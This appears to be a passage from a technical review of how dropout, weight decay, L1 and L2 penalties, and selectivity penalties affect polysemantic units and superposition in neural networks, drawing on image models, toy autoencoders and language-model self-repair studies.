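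Removing groups of conv5 units could help to distinguish copies of one feature from mixtures of several. In the network without channel dropout, removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. With channel dropout, if the units are copies of one feature, removing all of them should mainly damage the classes that depend on that feature. If they carry mixtures, the damage should spread to unrelated classes.

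### Features learned from handwritten digits

An early study of dropout found the opposite effect on single units. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) trained two autoencoders on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, but only one used dropout in that layer, at a rate of 0.5. Both reconstructed new digits about equally well.

Srivastava and colleagues then looked at the visual pattern each unit had learned. Without dropout, single units did not seem to detect anything meaningful. With dropout, they seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in different parts of the image. The researchers suggested that this is because dropout prevents co-adaptation, in which units correct each other's mistakes and are useful only in combination.

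The dropout penalty from the previous section discourages such combinations of large, cancelling contributions, at least with a linear readout. Suppose the contributions to an output must total 1. Two co-adapted units could contribute 5 and −4, or one unit could contribute 1 alone. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the penalty is the sum of the squared contributions, which is 41 for the pair and 1 for the single unit.

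Dropout also made activations sparser. The average activation fell from about 2.0 to 0.7, but this is weak evidence by itself, because a network can halve a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and double its outgoing weights without changing its output. The shape of the distribution is better evidence. Many activations clustered well above zero without dropout, whereas with dropout most were close to zero, with a sharp peak at zero.

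Sparse activations don't guarantee monosemantic units, since a rarely active unit could still respond to two unrelated strokes. The judgment about features was also informal and based on one pair of autoencoders.

Dropout does not always produce cleaner features, even on the same images. Srivastava and colleagues trained restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn a probability distribution over their inputs, on the same digits, also with 256 hidden units. Dropout again made activations sparser, but it made the features coarser than the sharply defined strokes learned without it.

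### Local codes in ten-class networks

Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, replaced visual judgment with a strict test. They call a unit a local code if its activations for one class do not overlap with its activations for any other input. For a unit that is on for class $A$, the condition is

$$\min_{x\in A}h(x)-\max_{x\notin A}h(x)>0.05 ,$$

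where activations lie between 0 and 1. This is stricter than class selectivity, which compares averages. Gale and colleagues also describe units that are off for one class and on for all others. Their formula gives negative values for these units, so it is unclear whether the totals include them.

The inputs were 500 artificial patterns of 500 bits, with 50 patterns in each of ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 bits that were always 1 in that class. A random third of the other 450 bits were also 1. A unit that adds up the bits in one block gets 50 for that block's class and about 17 for any other, so a single feature is enough to identify each class.

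Gale and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units to output a 50-bit pattern for each class. They trained more than 200 networks at each dropout rate, all of which reached 100% accuracy, and counted the local codes in the hidden layer.

| Dropout rate | Networks | Mean local codes | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 8–34 |
| 0.2 | 310 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 4–29 |
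| 0.5 | 260 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 7–41 |
| 0.7 | 250 | 34.5 | 8.1 | 15–57 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 73.8 | 24.5 | 0–125 |

Local codes became much more common at high dropout rates, but slightly less common at a rate of 0.2. That decrease of 2.3 is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be noise. Gale and colleagues do not explain it. At 0.5, local codes were only slightly more common than without dropout, so the large increase occurred at higher rates, which engineers seldom use.

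With only ten classes, many of these local codes must be duplicates. Each class has an average of 1.8 codes without dropout and 7.4 at a dropout rate of 0.9. Gale and colleagues suggest that the duplicates protect the network against noise. But at a rate of 0.9, dropout removes all the codes for a class with 7.4 of them about 46% of the time, so the network must also use other hidden units.

Those other units could be highly polysemantic. The paper doesn't state the size of the hidden layer in the dropout experiments, but if it had 500 units, as in some of the other experiments, local codes would make up only 15% of the layer at a dropout rate of 0.9. A local code isn't necessarily monosemantic either, since a unit with activations above 0.6 for one class and up to 0.5 for another would count as one.

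Two further experiments suggest that these results may not apply to image classifiers. Very few local codes appeared in the hidden layer when the networks had one output unit per class, as most image classifiers do. Local codes also became rarer when random changes made each class's block less consistent, and they disappeared when about 40% of the block's bits had switched to 0. Photographs of the same class seldom share a feature as reliable as these blocks.

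### Removing units from digit classifiers

Morcos and colleagues proposed that a network trained with dropout could become robust to it by copying the information in each unit to several others. They expected training to produce only as many copies as the dropout rate required. The network would then tolerate the removal of units up to roughly that rate but become less accurate beyond it.

For example, if a feature had three copies, a dropout rate of 0.3 would remove all of them 2.7% of the time. Removing 30% of the trained network's units at random would likewise eliminate about 2.7% of such features, but removing 60% would eliminate about 22%.

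Morcos and colleagues tested this by training MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 2,048 units at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some learned the correct labels, and others learned random labels, which they could only memorize. The researchers then removed more and more units and measured accuracy on the training images.

Both groups lost little accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels soon became much less accurate, as the copying explanation predicts. The networks trained on correct labels were much more robust, and their robustness was similar at all three dropout rates.

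This suggests that the networks with correct labels had more redundancy than dropout required. Identifying ten digits, unlike memorizing random labels, leaves plenty of spare capacity in 2,048 units. When a layer has many spare units, it matters little that copying is an inefficient way to protect information from noise, which was why Srivastava and colleagues had dismissed it as a poor solution.

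The experiment doesn't show that dropout caused the redundancy, because it did not include a network without dropout. Morcos and colleagues also did not count copies or examine what the units responded to, so the results don't show whether dropout made units more or less polysemantic.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the conditions in the five experiments.

| Network | Dropout | Width and task | Would copies raise the measure? | Result |
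|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet with and without fully connected dropout | After the measured layer | 256 units, 205 scene types | No, for unique detectors | More object detectors with dropout |
| AlexNet with channel dropout | On the measured layer, at 0.5 | 256 units, 365 scene types | Probably | Far fewer interpretable units |
| Digit autoencoder | On the measured layer, at 0.5 | 256 units, image reconstruction | Yes | More recognizable features |
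| Ten-class networks | On the measured layer, at 0.2 to 0.9 | Width not stated, ten simple features | Yes | Slightly fewer local codes at 0.2, many more above 0.5 |
| Digit classifiers | On the hidden layers, at 0.1 to 0.3 | 2,048 units, ten digits | Yes | Little loss up to the dropout rate |

The location of dropout can explain the two AlexNet results. Dropout after conv5 can improve what the layer learns without making its units unreliable. When dropout is applied to conv5 itself, the units become unreliable, so training favors spreading each feature over several of them. If there are too few units, the network may then have to mix features.

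Spare width can explain why dropout on the measured layer had such different effects in AlexNet and the ten-class networks. A layer with hundreds of units can hold several detectors for each of ten classes, but conv5 has to represent many more concepts. This fits with what Bereska and colleagues found, that dropout reduces the number of effective features most in narrow networks. Width does not explain the result for the digit autoencoder, which had as many hidden units as conv5. Its features were simpler, and the only evidence is a visual comparison, so it isn't clear how many distinct features its units detected.

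The measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a layer has ten monosemantic units, each for a different feature, and many mixed units. After training with dropout, it has 20 monosemantic units, four for each of five features. The number of local codes has doubled, but the number of unique detectors has halved. Neither count shows whether the remaining units became more mixed.

The dropout rate matters too, but no experiment on large image networks has varied it while measuring single units in this way. One could train AlexNets with channel dropout at several rates and with conv5 layers of 256, 768 and 2,048 units. If detectors disappear because the layer has too few units, wider layers should lose fewer of them. Counting both unique detectors and all labelled units would show how much of any improvement comes from duplicate detectors.

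The direction of dropout's effect on polysemanticity can vary even when the features are known. Plettscher measured how many features influenced each unit in small artificial networks in *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, and found that this number changed inconsistently during training both with and without 50% dropout.

### Language models with and without dropout

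Dropout was standard in early transformer language models. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) write in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a rate of 0.1, while the developers of recent open models such as LLaMA do not report using any. Liu and colleagues describe a trend toward pretraining large models without dropout. Some developers may have used dropout without reporting it, and companies may use different settings for models whose training they do not describe.

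This changed because pretraining now usually passes through the data only once. A model that seldom sees the same text twice has little opportunity to overfit, so it gains less from regularization. Developers may still use dropout when they fine-tune a model on a small dataset for several epochs, as Liu and colleagues did in some of their tests.

The researchers pretrained BERT, which fills in missing words, with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1. They also pretrained Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token. They compared Pythia models trained without dropout, with a rate of 0.3 throughout training, and with dropout only during the first 35% of training.

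The models without dropout had the lowest loss. They did better on grammar and question answering, and slightly better on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Dropout early in training was also worse than none. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a dropout rate of 0.15 was less harmful than 0.3 but still slowed learning.

Liu and colleagues then tested how easily they could change facts stored in BERT. They reassigned the answers within each type of fact, for example by giving one country's capital to another country. After teaching the model the new answers with some phrasings, they tested it on others. They used two editing methods:

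- MEND starts with the gradient from ordinary fine-tuning and uses a small trained network to turn it into a change to the model's weights. The change should affect the chosen fact but not others.
- ReFT leaves the model's weights alone and learns to adjust its activations along a few directions.

With enough training, MEND was significantly more successful on the model without dropout, across five random seeds. ReFT showed no significant difference.

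Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes the model store several independent copies of a fact. A change to the weights might then alter one copy but not the others. This would explain the result with MEND, but they did not look for the copies. The model without dropout was also better at its original task, which might have made it easier to edit. Comparing models with the same loss would help separate these explanations.

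Even if the copies exist, the neurons that hold them could be either monosemantic or polysemantic.

### Self-repair

If redundancy in language models came mainly from dropout, models trained without dropout should rarely compensate for removed parts. Researchers have tested for compensation by removing attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They call it self-repair when other components partly make up for the loss.

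*Copy Suppression* (2023) examines self-repair in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name. Three "name mover" heads normally copy "Mary" to the output. After their removal, two kinds of later heads compensate:

- Backup heads, which contribute little to the answer in normal operation, pay more attention to the correct name and copy it.
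- Negative heads, which normally make that name less likely, pay less attention to it and so suppress it less.

Only the backup heads resemble spare copies. The negative heads contribute to self-repair by doing less of what they usually do, so it can occur even if no other component carries the same information.

GPT-2's training used dropout, which could have favoured backup heads. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in language models trained without dropout. When they removed one attention layer, another layer compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. Language models therefore don't need dropout to develop self-repair, although dropout might still make it stronger.

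McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers suppress the most likely next token. If removing an attention layer makes that token less likely, these MLP layers may suppress it less, much as the negative heads do. Part of the compensation may therefore come from this balancing function rather than from copies.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the tests to several model families and sizes, using ordinary training text instead of one narrow task. When a single attention head was removed, self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts. Sometimes the rest of the model overcorrected, compensating for more than the head had originally contributed.

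One cause was the final layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the stream consists of two perpendicular parts with lengths 4 and 3, so its length is 5. If removing a head eliminates the part of length 3, the stream's length falls to 4, and the remaining part becomes 25% larger after normalization. If that part also supports the correct token, its growth offsets some of the head's lost effect, even though no component has changed its behaviour.

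Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less when the head is removed. They also discuss a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer moves the residual stream a little closer to the final prediction. If one layer contributes less than usual, later layers have more left to correct, which would produce self-repair without any training noise.

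These experiments all concern heads and layers, so they provide little evidence about single neurons. They do show that a model's robustness to missing parts is not a reliable sign of copied features. To measure how much dropout adds to self-repair, one would have to compare models that differ only in dropout rate.

### No direct count in language models

No one seems to have published a count of polysemantic neurons in language models at different dropout rates. *Polysemantic Dropout* removes neurons only after training. It tests whether medical models tolerate more removals when they answer medical questions, and attributes any such tolerance to greater redundancy.

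The method removes a layer's most active neurons five at a time, up to 30, until the meaning of the answer changes. In a model for eye medicine based on Llama 2, removing these neurons changed about 91% of answers to familiar questions at layer 7, 74% at layer 15 and 56% at layer 22. These models can therefore be sensitive to losing a few highly active neurons, even if they would tolerate losing many random ones.

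The results give limited support to the redundancy explanation. The raw tolerance scores separated familiar from unfamiliar questions with an accuracy measure of 0.48 to 0.58 for the eye medicine model and 0.69 to 0.73 for a mental health model, where 0.5 is chance. Further statistical processing raised this measure to between 0.83 and 0.96, but it did not measure redundancy more directly. An answer may also survive the removals because the model is confident in it, even if the model has no redundant copies of the relevant features.

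Liu and colleagues have released their code and pretrained models, so it would be practical to count polysemantic neurons directly. Raters could judge a random sample of MLP neurons from Pythia models trained at different dropout rates, looking at each neuron's full range of activations without knowing which model it came from. The test should correct for word identity. Correlations between neurons would reveal copies, and the number of effective features would show whether the model had dropped some features. Because dropout raises the loss, the models should be compared at equal loss as well as at equal training time.

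## Weight decay and sparsity penalties

Weight decay and L1 penalties are explicit terms in the training objective, whereas dropout's penalty is implicit. Whether features align with units depends on the penalty, how often features occur together, and whether activations can be negative. From the penalty alone, only L1 would seem able to align them, because rotating a layer can change its L1 penalty but not its L2 penalty.

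### L2 and L1 penalties under rotation

Suppose a layer has two units and a feature is present at strength 1. If the feature lies on the first unit's axis, the activation vector is (1, 0). After a 45-degree rotation, it is (0.71, 0.71). The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, is 1 for both vectors. The L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, is 1 for the first and 1.41 for the second. In a layer of $m$ units, the L1 norm of a vector with an L2 norm of 1 ranges from 1, when the vector lies on an axis, to $\sqrt m$, when it is spread evenly over all units.

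The same holds for weights. If a rotation $Q$ acts on a linear layer's incoming weights and the outgoing weights undo it, then

$$\|QW_{\text{in}}\|_F^2+\|W_{\text{out}}Q^{\top}\|_F^2=\|W_{\text{in}}\|_F^2+\|W_{\text{out}}\|_F^2 .$$

Weight decay therefore gives the same penalty to a code with one feature per unit and to a rotated version of it. But with a ReLU between the two sets of weights, some sets of axes may need smaller weights than others.

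The optimizer can also affect whether weight decay depends on the axes. AdamW shrinks every weight by the same factor, so its decay step does not depend on the axes, although the rest of its update does. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss instead, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by a different number for each weight, which makes the decay depend on the axes too.

An L1 penalty on activations depends on the axes but does not always favour alignment. Take two independent features, each active with probability $q$ and otherwise zero, with values spread uniformly between −1 and 1 when active. With one feature per unit, the average L1 norm is $q$. After a 45-degree rotation, it is

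$$1.41\,q-0.47\,q^2 .$$

The aligned code has the lower penalty at $q=0.1$ (0.100 compared with 0.137), but the rotated code has the lower penalty at $q=1$ (0.94 compared with 1). The two penalties are equal at about $q=0.88$, so the penalty separates sparse features but mixes features that are almost always active.

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on mixtures of six independent, uniformly distributed variables. L1 penalties on the activations, at a range of strengths, did not separate the variables into different units, and neither did L1 penalties on the weights. When they instead trained an autoencoder on six mutually exclusive categories, an L1 penalty on the activations separated the categories into different units.

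### Weight decay and the number of features

Weight decay can still change how many features a layer represents. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used it to control superposition in a version of the toy model from Elhage and colleagues. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\eta$ the step size, each training step adds the following change to the optimizer's usual update:

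$$\Delta w_i=\begin{cases}-\eta\lambda\,w_i & \text{if }\lambda\ge 0\\[4pt] -\eta\lambda\,w_i\left(\dfrac{1}{\|w_i\|}-1\right) & \text{if }\lambda<0.\end{cases}$$

This is ordinary weight decay when $\lambda$ is positive. A negative $\lambda$ instead pulls every feature direction toward length 1, so a direction of length 0.5 grows and one of length 2 shrinks. Negative decay is therefore a separate intervention that directly pushes the network to represent every feature.

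The models had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 hidden dimensions. On average, one feature was active per input, and some features were much more common than others. After training, most feature directions had a length close to either 0 or 1, so Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its length was above one half:

$$\phi_{1/2}=\frac{\text{number of features with }\|w_i\|>\tfrac12}{n}.$$

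With strongly negative weight decay, $\phi_{1/2}$ was close to 1, so the model represented nearly all 1,000 features. With strong positive decay, $\phi_{1/2}$ fell to roughly $m/n$, so the model represented about 100 features in 100 dimensions. The pattern held for many distributions of feature frequency.

A simple calculation shows why decay has this effect. Suppose a feature is active with probability $q$, at strength 1, and its direction has squared length $a$ and overlaps with no other. The model reconstructs the feature at strength $a$, so its expected error plus an ordinary L2 penalty is

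$$q\,(1-a)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,a ,$$

which is lowest at $a=1-\lambda/(4q)$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.01$, a feature that is active 10% of the time keeps a squared length of 0.975. One that is active 1% of the time keeps 0.75, and one that is active less than 0.25% of the time disappears. Decay removes rare features first, and without them the remaining features may no longer need to share dimensions. The exact thresholds don't carry over to the experiments, which used a modified AdamW, but there too the frequent features were the ones that survived.

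The models came closest to representing exactly the $m$ most common features, without overlap, at a weight decay of about 0.5. Weaker decay could leave some superposition, while stronger decay could remove features that would have fit without interference.

The experiments also don't show how much superposition ordinary decay removes compared with no decay, because the ten settings ran from −1 to 1 in steps of about 0.22, which skips zero. Much of the difference between strong and weak superposition therefore comes from comparing decay with negative decay, which forces features to be represented.

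The fraction $\phi_{1/2}$ doesn't measure whether units are mixed, because it depends only on the lengths of the feature directions, which rotation doesn't change. Neither the toy model's loss nor the decay rule favours one feature per unit. The fraction also doesn't measure whether features can be recovered, since two features with the same direction of length 1 would both count as represented, although no decoder could tell them apart.

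$\phi_{1/2}$ depends on the model's width as well as on weight decay. *Emergent phases of superposition* varies the width of the same toy model, with 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 are active on average. In narrow models, some features have directions of almost zero length, but as the width increases, the model eventually represents all of them. Comparisons between decay settings are therefore informative only at the same width and sparsity.

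When features are correlated, weight decay can favour overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues report that when Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on correlated features with weight decay, the autoencoders arranged the features in clusters and circles. In the extreme case, two features always occur together at the same strength. Reconstructing both takes a total squared length of 2 if their directions are perpendicular, but only 1 if they share a direction, because each then contributes to the other's reconstruction.

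The evidence from language models is indirect. Liu and colleagues examined the output matrices of models from four families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each row of these matrices corresponds to a token, which they treated as a feature. There were far more tokens than dimensions, yet every row had a nonzero length, so they concluded that the models are strongly superposed. They expect weight decay to suppress superposition in language models too, but they did not train any with different amounts of decay. Output matrices also provide no information about the neurons in MLP layers.

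### Weight decay and training trajectories

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, seems at first to reach the opposite conclusion, that weight decay compresses several tasks into a "superposition subspace". In grokking, a network first memorizes its training data and only much later starts to generalize. Xu trained two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97, and in some runs also on the sum of two squares. None of the networks generalized without weight decay.

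For each network that did, Xu saved the weights throughout training and calculated how far they had moved from their initial values. Xu then used principal component analysis to find the main directions of this movement in the space of roughly 300,000 weights, rebuilt the final network from the first $k$ directions, and recorded the smallest $k$ that gave over 90% accuracy on every task. The table shows the averages over three random seeds.

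| Weight decay | Directions needed, two tasks | Directions needed, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

Stronger decay generally led to fewer directions, though not at every step. This does not conflict with the toy model result, because Xu counted directions in which the weights of the whole network moved during training, while the toy model's measure counts feature directions in the activation space of one layer. If the weights had moved in a straight line, a single direction would be enough to rebuild the final network, however many features it represented.

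The number of directions may therefore reflect the path of training more than the solution. On two tasks, networks with a decay of 0.1 took about 98,000 steps to generalize, while those with a decay of 1.0 took about 13,000, so the path had more time to change direction at the lower decay. The solutions were not simple in the usual sense, because accuracy fell to chance when Xu kept only the 64 largest of the 128 components of the change in each weight matrix.

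Xu did not measure what individual units responded to or how many features each layer represented, so the networks could have become more or less polysemantic as decay increased. Training sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations would test whether the number of effective features fell with stronger decay, as the toy model suggests.

### Incidental polysemanticity

L1 penalties can leave a layer with polysemantic units even when there are enough units for every feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. It happens when random initial weights assign two features to the same unit and training then strengthens the assignment. They found that regularization and noise in the units can each cause it.

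Their toy model is an autoencoder with $n$ features, at least as many units and the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx)$. Every training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1, so the activation vector is always one of the feature directions $w_i$. With an L1 penalty on activations, the loss is

$$L=\sum_i\Big[\big(1-\|w_i\|^2\big)^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2+\lambda\|w_i\|_1\Big].$$

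Apart from constant factors, gradient descent changes each direction at the rate

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=\big(1-\|w_i\|^2\big)\,w_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,w_j-\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i).$$

The first term increases every weight in proportion to its size until the direction has a length of about 1. The second reduces interference between features. The third, which comes from the L1 penalty, shrinks all nonzero weights at the same rate, whatever their size.

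Leaving interference aside, a weight grows only if its absolute value is above

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\|w_i\|^2}.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, this threshold is 0.1 when the squared length is 0.9, and 0.2 when it is 0.95. Weights above the threshold grow and the others shrink. As the direction gets longer, the threshold rises and eliminates larger weights, until only one remains. This takes time proportional to $1/\lambda$. The feature usually ends up on the unit where its weight was largest at the start.

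Any two features have a $1/m$ chance of landing on the same unit. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere, so only the larger weight survives and the other feature has to use a different unit. If the signs are opposite, the inner product is negative and the output ReLU removes the interference. Nothing then separates the features, and the unit ends up with a weight of 1 for one and −1 for the other.

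For $n$ features in a layer of $m$ units, the expected number of polysemantic units is about $n^2/(4m)$, so doubling the width only halves it. With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic units in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained models across this range of widths and found counts close to these predictions. At the smallest width, about half of the features share a unit, while about 64 units are unused.

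These units are polysemantic without superposition, if superposition means having more features than dimensions. Two features share one dimension, in opposite directions, even though the layer has room to separate them. Increasing the width would therefore not reliably remove this kind of polysemanticity from a trained network.

Without the L1 penalty, this hidden layer has no preferred axes, and a typical unit would have nonzero weights for every feature. The penalty aligns features with units, and the incidental polysemanticity that remains comes from cases where it aligns two features with the same unit. It would therefore be misleading to say that the penalty makes the layer more polysemantic overall.

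The result also depends on the training data, in which features never occur together. If both features of a shared unit were active at once, they would cancel and the model would miss both. But this error might not be enough to separate them once training has put them on one unit. Shifting one feature's direction slightly toward an unused unit reduces the error in proportion to the square of the shift, while the L1 penalty rises in proportion to the shift. A small enough shift therefore increases the total loss, so the pair can stay on one unit. Frequent co-occurrence might still prevent such pairs from forming earlier in training.

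A ReLU on the hidden units would rule out this kind of sharing, because the feature with the negative weight would produce an activation of zero and the network could not recover that feature. This limits how directly the toy model applies to ordinary ReLU layers, although Shi and colleagues note that Lecomte's group also observed incidental polysemanticity in trained models.

Noise can replace the L1 penalty only if it treats the unit axes differently from other directions, as dropout does. Independent Gaussian noise of equal variance is the same in every direction, so it would not align features with units in this model's linear hidden layer.

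### Non-negative activations with L2 penalties

L2 penalties can also separate features into different units if activations cannot be negative. Whittington and colleagues call an L2 penalty on activations an energy cost, by analogy with the energy biological neurons use when they fire. Their theory describes data using factors, which are independent variables such as an object's size and position. Each factor $e_k$ has a mean of zero and ranges from $-a$ to $a$.

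In the linear version, unit $j$ has the activation

$$z_j=\sum_k M_{jk}\,e_k+b_j .$$

The bias $b_j$ must be large enough to keep the activation nonnegative for every input. Since the factors are independent, they sometimes all take the values that lower the activation most, so the bias must be at least $a\sum_k|M_{jk}|$. The unit's mean squared activation is its variance plus $b_j^2$, so a larger bias uses more energy.

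Suppose two factors are each uniform between −1 and 1, and a unit has weights of 0.8 and −0.6 for them. Its bias must then be at least 1.4. The table compares a code with one factor per unit to a rotated code in which the first unit has these weights and the second has weights of 0.6 and 0.8.

| Code | Biases | Total variance | Sum of squared biases | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per unit | 1 and 1 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
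| Rotated | 1.4 and 1.4 | 0.67 | 3.92 | 4.59 |

Without the constraint, no biases would be necessary and both codes would have an energy of 0.67. Non-negativity is what makes the L2 penalty depend on the axes. More generally, if the total variance is fixed at $C$ and each factor has variance $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible energy for given weights is

$$\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)C+a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}| .$$

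The last term is zero only if every unit responds to at most one factor.

Fixing the variance prevents the network from reducing the activation penalty by making all its activations tiny. In practice, an L2 penalty on the weights does this, because tiny activations need large outgoing weights. Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks with a hidden layer of 188 units on mixtures of six factors. Units specialized in single factors when the networks had non-negative activations, an activation penalty and a weight penalty. Removing any one of the three led to mixed units, so the result is not evidence that weight decay alone produces monosemantic units.

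The penalties don't discourage duplicate units. Replacing one unit with four copies, each with half the activation and half the outgoing weights, leaves both the energy and the weight penalty unchanged. The theory therefore predicts monosemantic units but does not determine how many units represent each factor.

It also does not cover nonlinear codes, as Whittington's group acknowledge in a correction to the original paper. They give a counterexample with two factors and four ReLU units. With $u=(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$, the activations are

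$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(v),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(-u),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(-v).$$

Every unit depends on both factors, but the total energy is 0.67, half that of the best linear code with the same outgoing weight norm. Pairs of ReLU units can represent positive and negative values without a bias, so they avoid the penalty on mixing. Using $e_1$ and $e_2$ instead of $u$ and $v$ would give the same energy, so the penalty no longer favours either code.

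The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore experimental. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, all layers separated the factors when the inputs were linear mixtures of them. When the inputs were cubed, only the later layers separated the factors. Near the output, where the next step is a linear readout, the networks may have learned codes that are nearly linear in the factors.

### Factors with a limited joint range

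Features in real data are rarely independent. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found the exact condition under which the linear theory still gives one factor per unit. They consider autoencoders with non-negative activations, L2 penalties on activations and weights, and more units than factors. The condition depends mostly on which combinations of extreme factor values occur.

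The two factors again range from −1 to 1, have a mean of zero and are uncorrelated. If a mixed unit adds them with equal weights, its bias depends on the lowest value their sum reaches. That value is −2 if both factors can be −1 at once, but a smaller bias is enough if they never come close to their minimums together.

To see when mixing lowers the penalty, suppose the data fill a square with its four corners cut off, so that $|s_1|+|s_2|\le c$. A code with one factor per unit needs two biases of 1 for any $c\ge 1$. After a 45-degree rotation, each unit needs a bias of $c/\sqrt2$. Both codes have the same variance, so the comparison depends only on the biases.

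| Data | Squared biases, one factor per unit | Squared biases, rotated code | Cheaper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full square, $c=2$ | 2 | 4 | One factor per unit |
| Corners cut, $c=1.5$ | 2 | 2.25 | One factor per unit |
| Corners cut, $c=1.2$ | 2 | 1.44 | Rotated |

In general, the best code for two such factors has one factor per unit if the smallest convex shape containing all the data points encloses the circle of radius 1, and mixed units otherwise. When the factors are correlated or have different ranges, an ellipse replaces the circle. If the data include every combination of the factors' extreme values, the factors always separate, even if they are correlated. The condition does not depend on the strength of the weight penalty.

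Dorrell and colleagues checked the condition on many artificial datasets. In one case, removing a single critical data point changed the best code from separate to mixed. A standard measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not predict which datasets would lead to mixing.

They then tested whether the same pattern appears in nonlinear networks. In one task, a network received an image with a single bright pixel and had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and its position within that region. The hidden layer used ReLU units and L2 penalties on activity and weights. When the two answers were independent, different units encoded them, but this did not happen without the penalties and the ReLU. Removing corner combinations of the two answers from the training data made units increasingly mixed, while removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlating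 the answers while keeping their full range of combinations caused less mixing than removing corners, even when the mutual information between the answers was the same.

This could explain some polysemantic units without superposition or chance. A layer with plenty of spare units can still save energy by mixing two features if they never take extreme values together in the training data. Ordinary training does not fully match the theory. ReLU layers and weight decay are common, but most networks have no explicit L2 penalty on activations, and the theory's weight penalty only keeps activations from shrinking. To measure how much of the effect carries over to ordinary training, one could train the same ReLU network with weight decay alone, with an activation penalty alone and with both, on data with and without these combinations of extreme values.

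## Selectivity penalties, sparse weights and adversarial training

Weight decay and L1 penalties depend on the size of weights or activations, regardless of what the units respond to. Researchers have also tried to control unit responses directly, by changing class selectivity, steering small models toward monosemantic units, or allowing each unit only a few connections. Adversarial training is meant to make networks resistant to deliberately altered inputs, but it also changes the number of effective features.

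### Rewarding and penalizing class selectivity

Removing a selective unit from a trained network shows how much that network relies on it, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, made class selectivity part of the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L-\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac1{m_l}\sum_{k=1}^{m_l}\text{selectivity}_{lk}.$$

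Here $N$ is the number of convolutional layers and $m_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative $\alpha$ penalizes it. The sum leaves out the output layer because its units must be selective for the network to classify inputs.

The table shows the effect of penalizing selectivity in networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs from 200 classes. There were 20 networks at each setting.

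| Network and data | Mean selectivity without penalty | Mean selectivity with penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | Not significant |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 points |
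| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

The best setting for ResNet-18, $\alpha=-1$, raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A unit's average activation for the other classes is 48% of the average for its best class when its selectivity is 0.35, and 64% when its selectivity is 0.22.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three architectures, even at the smallest strength tested. In ResNet-18, accuracy fell to about 25% at $\alpha=5$. In ResNet-20, the reward also produced many dead units, but these did not explain the drop in accuracy. When Leavitt and Morcos switched to a leaky ReLU, which has a nonzero slope for negative inputs, the dead units disappeared but accuracy barely recovered.

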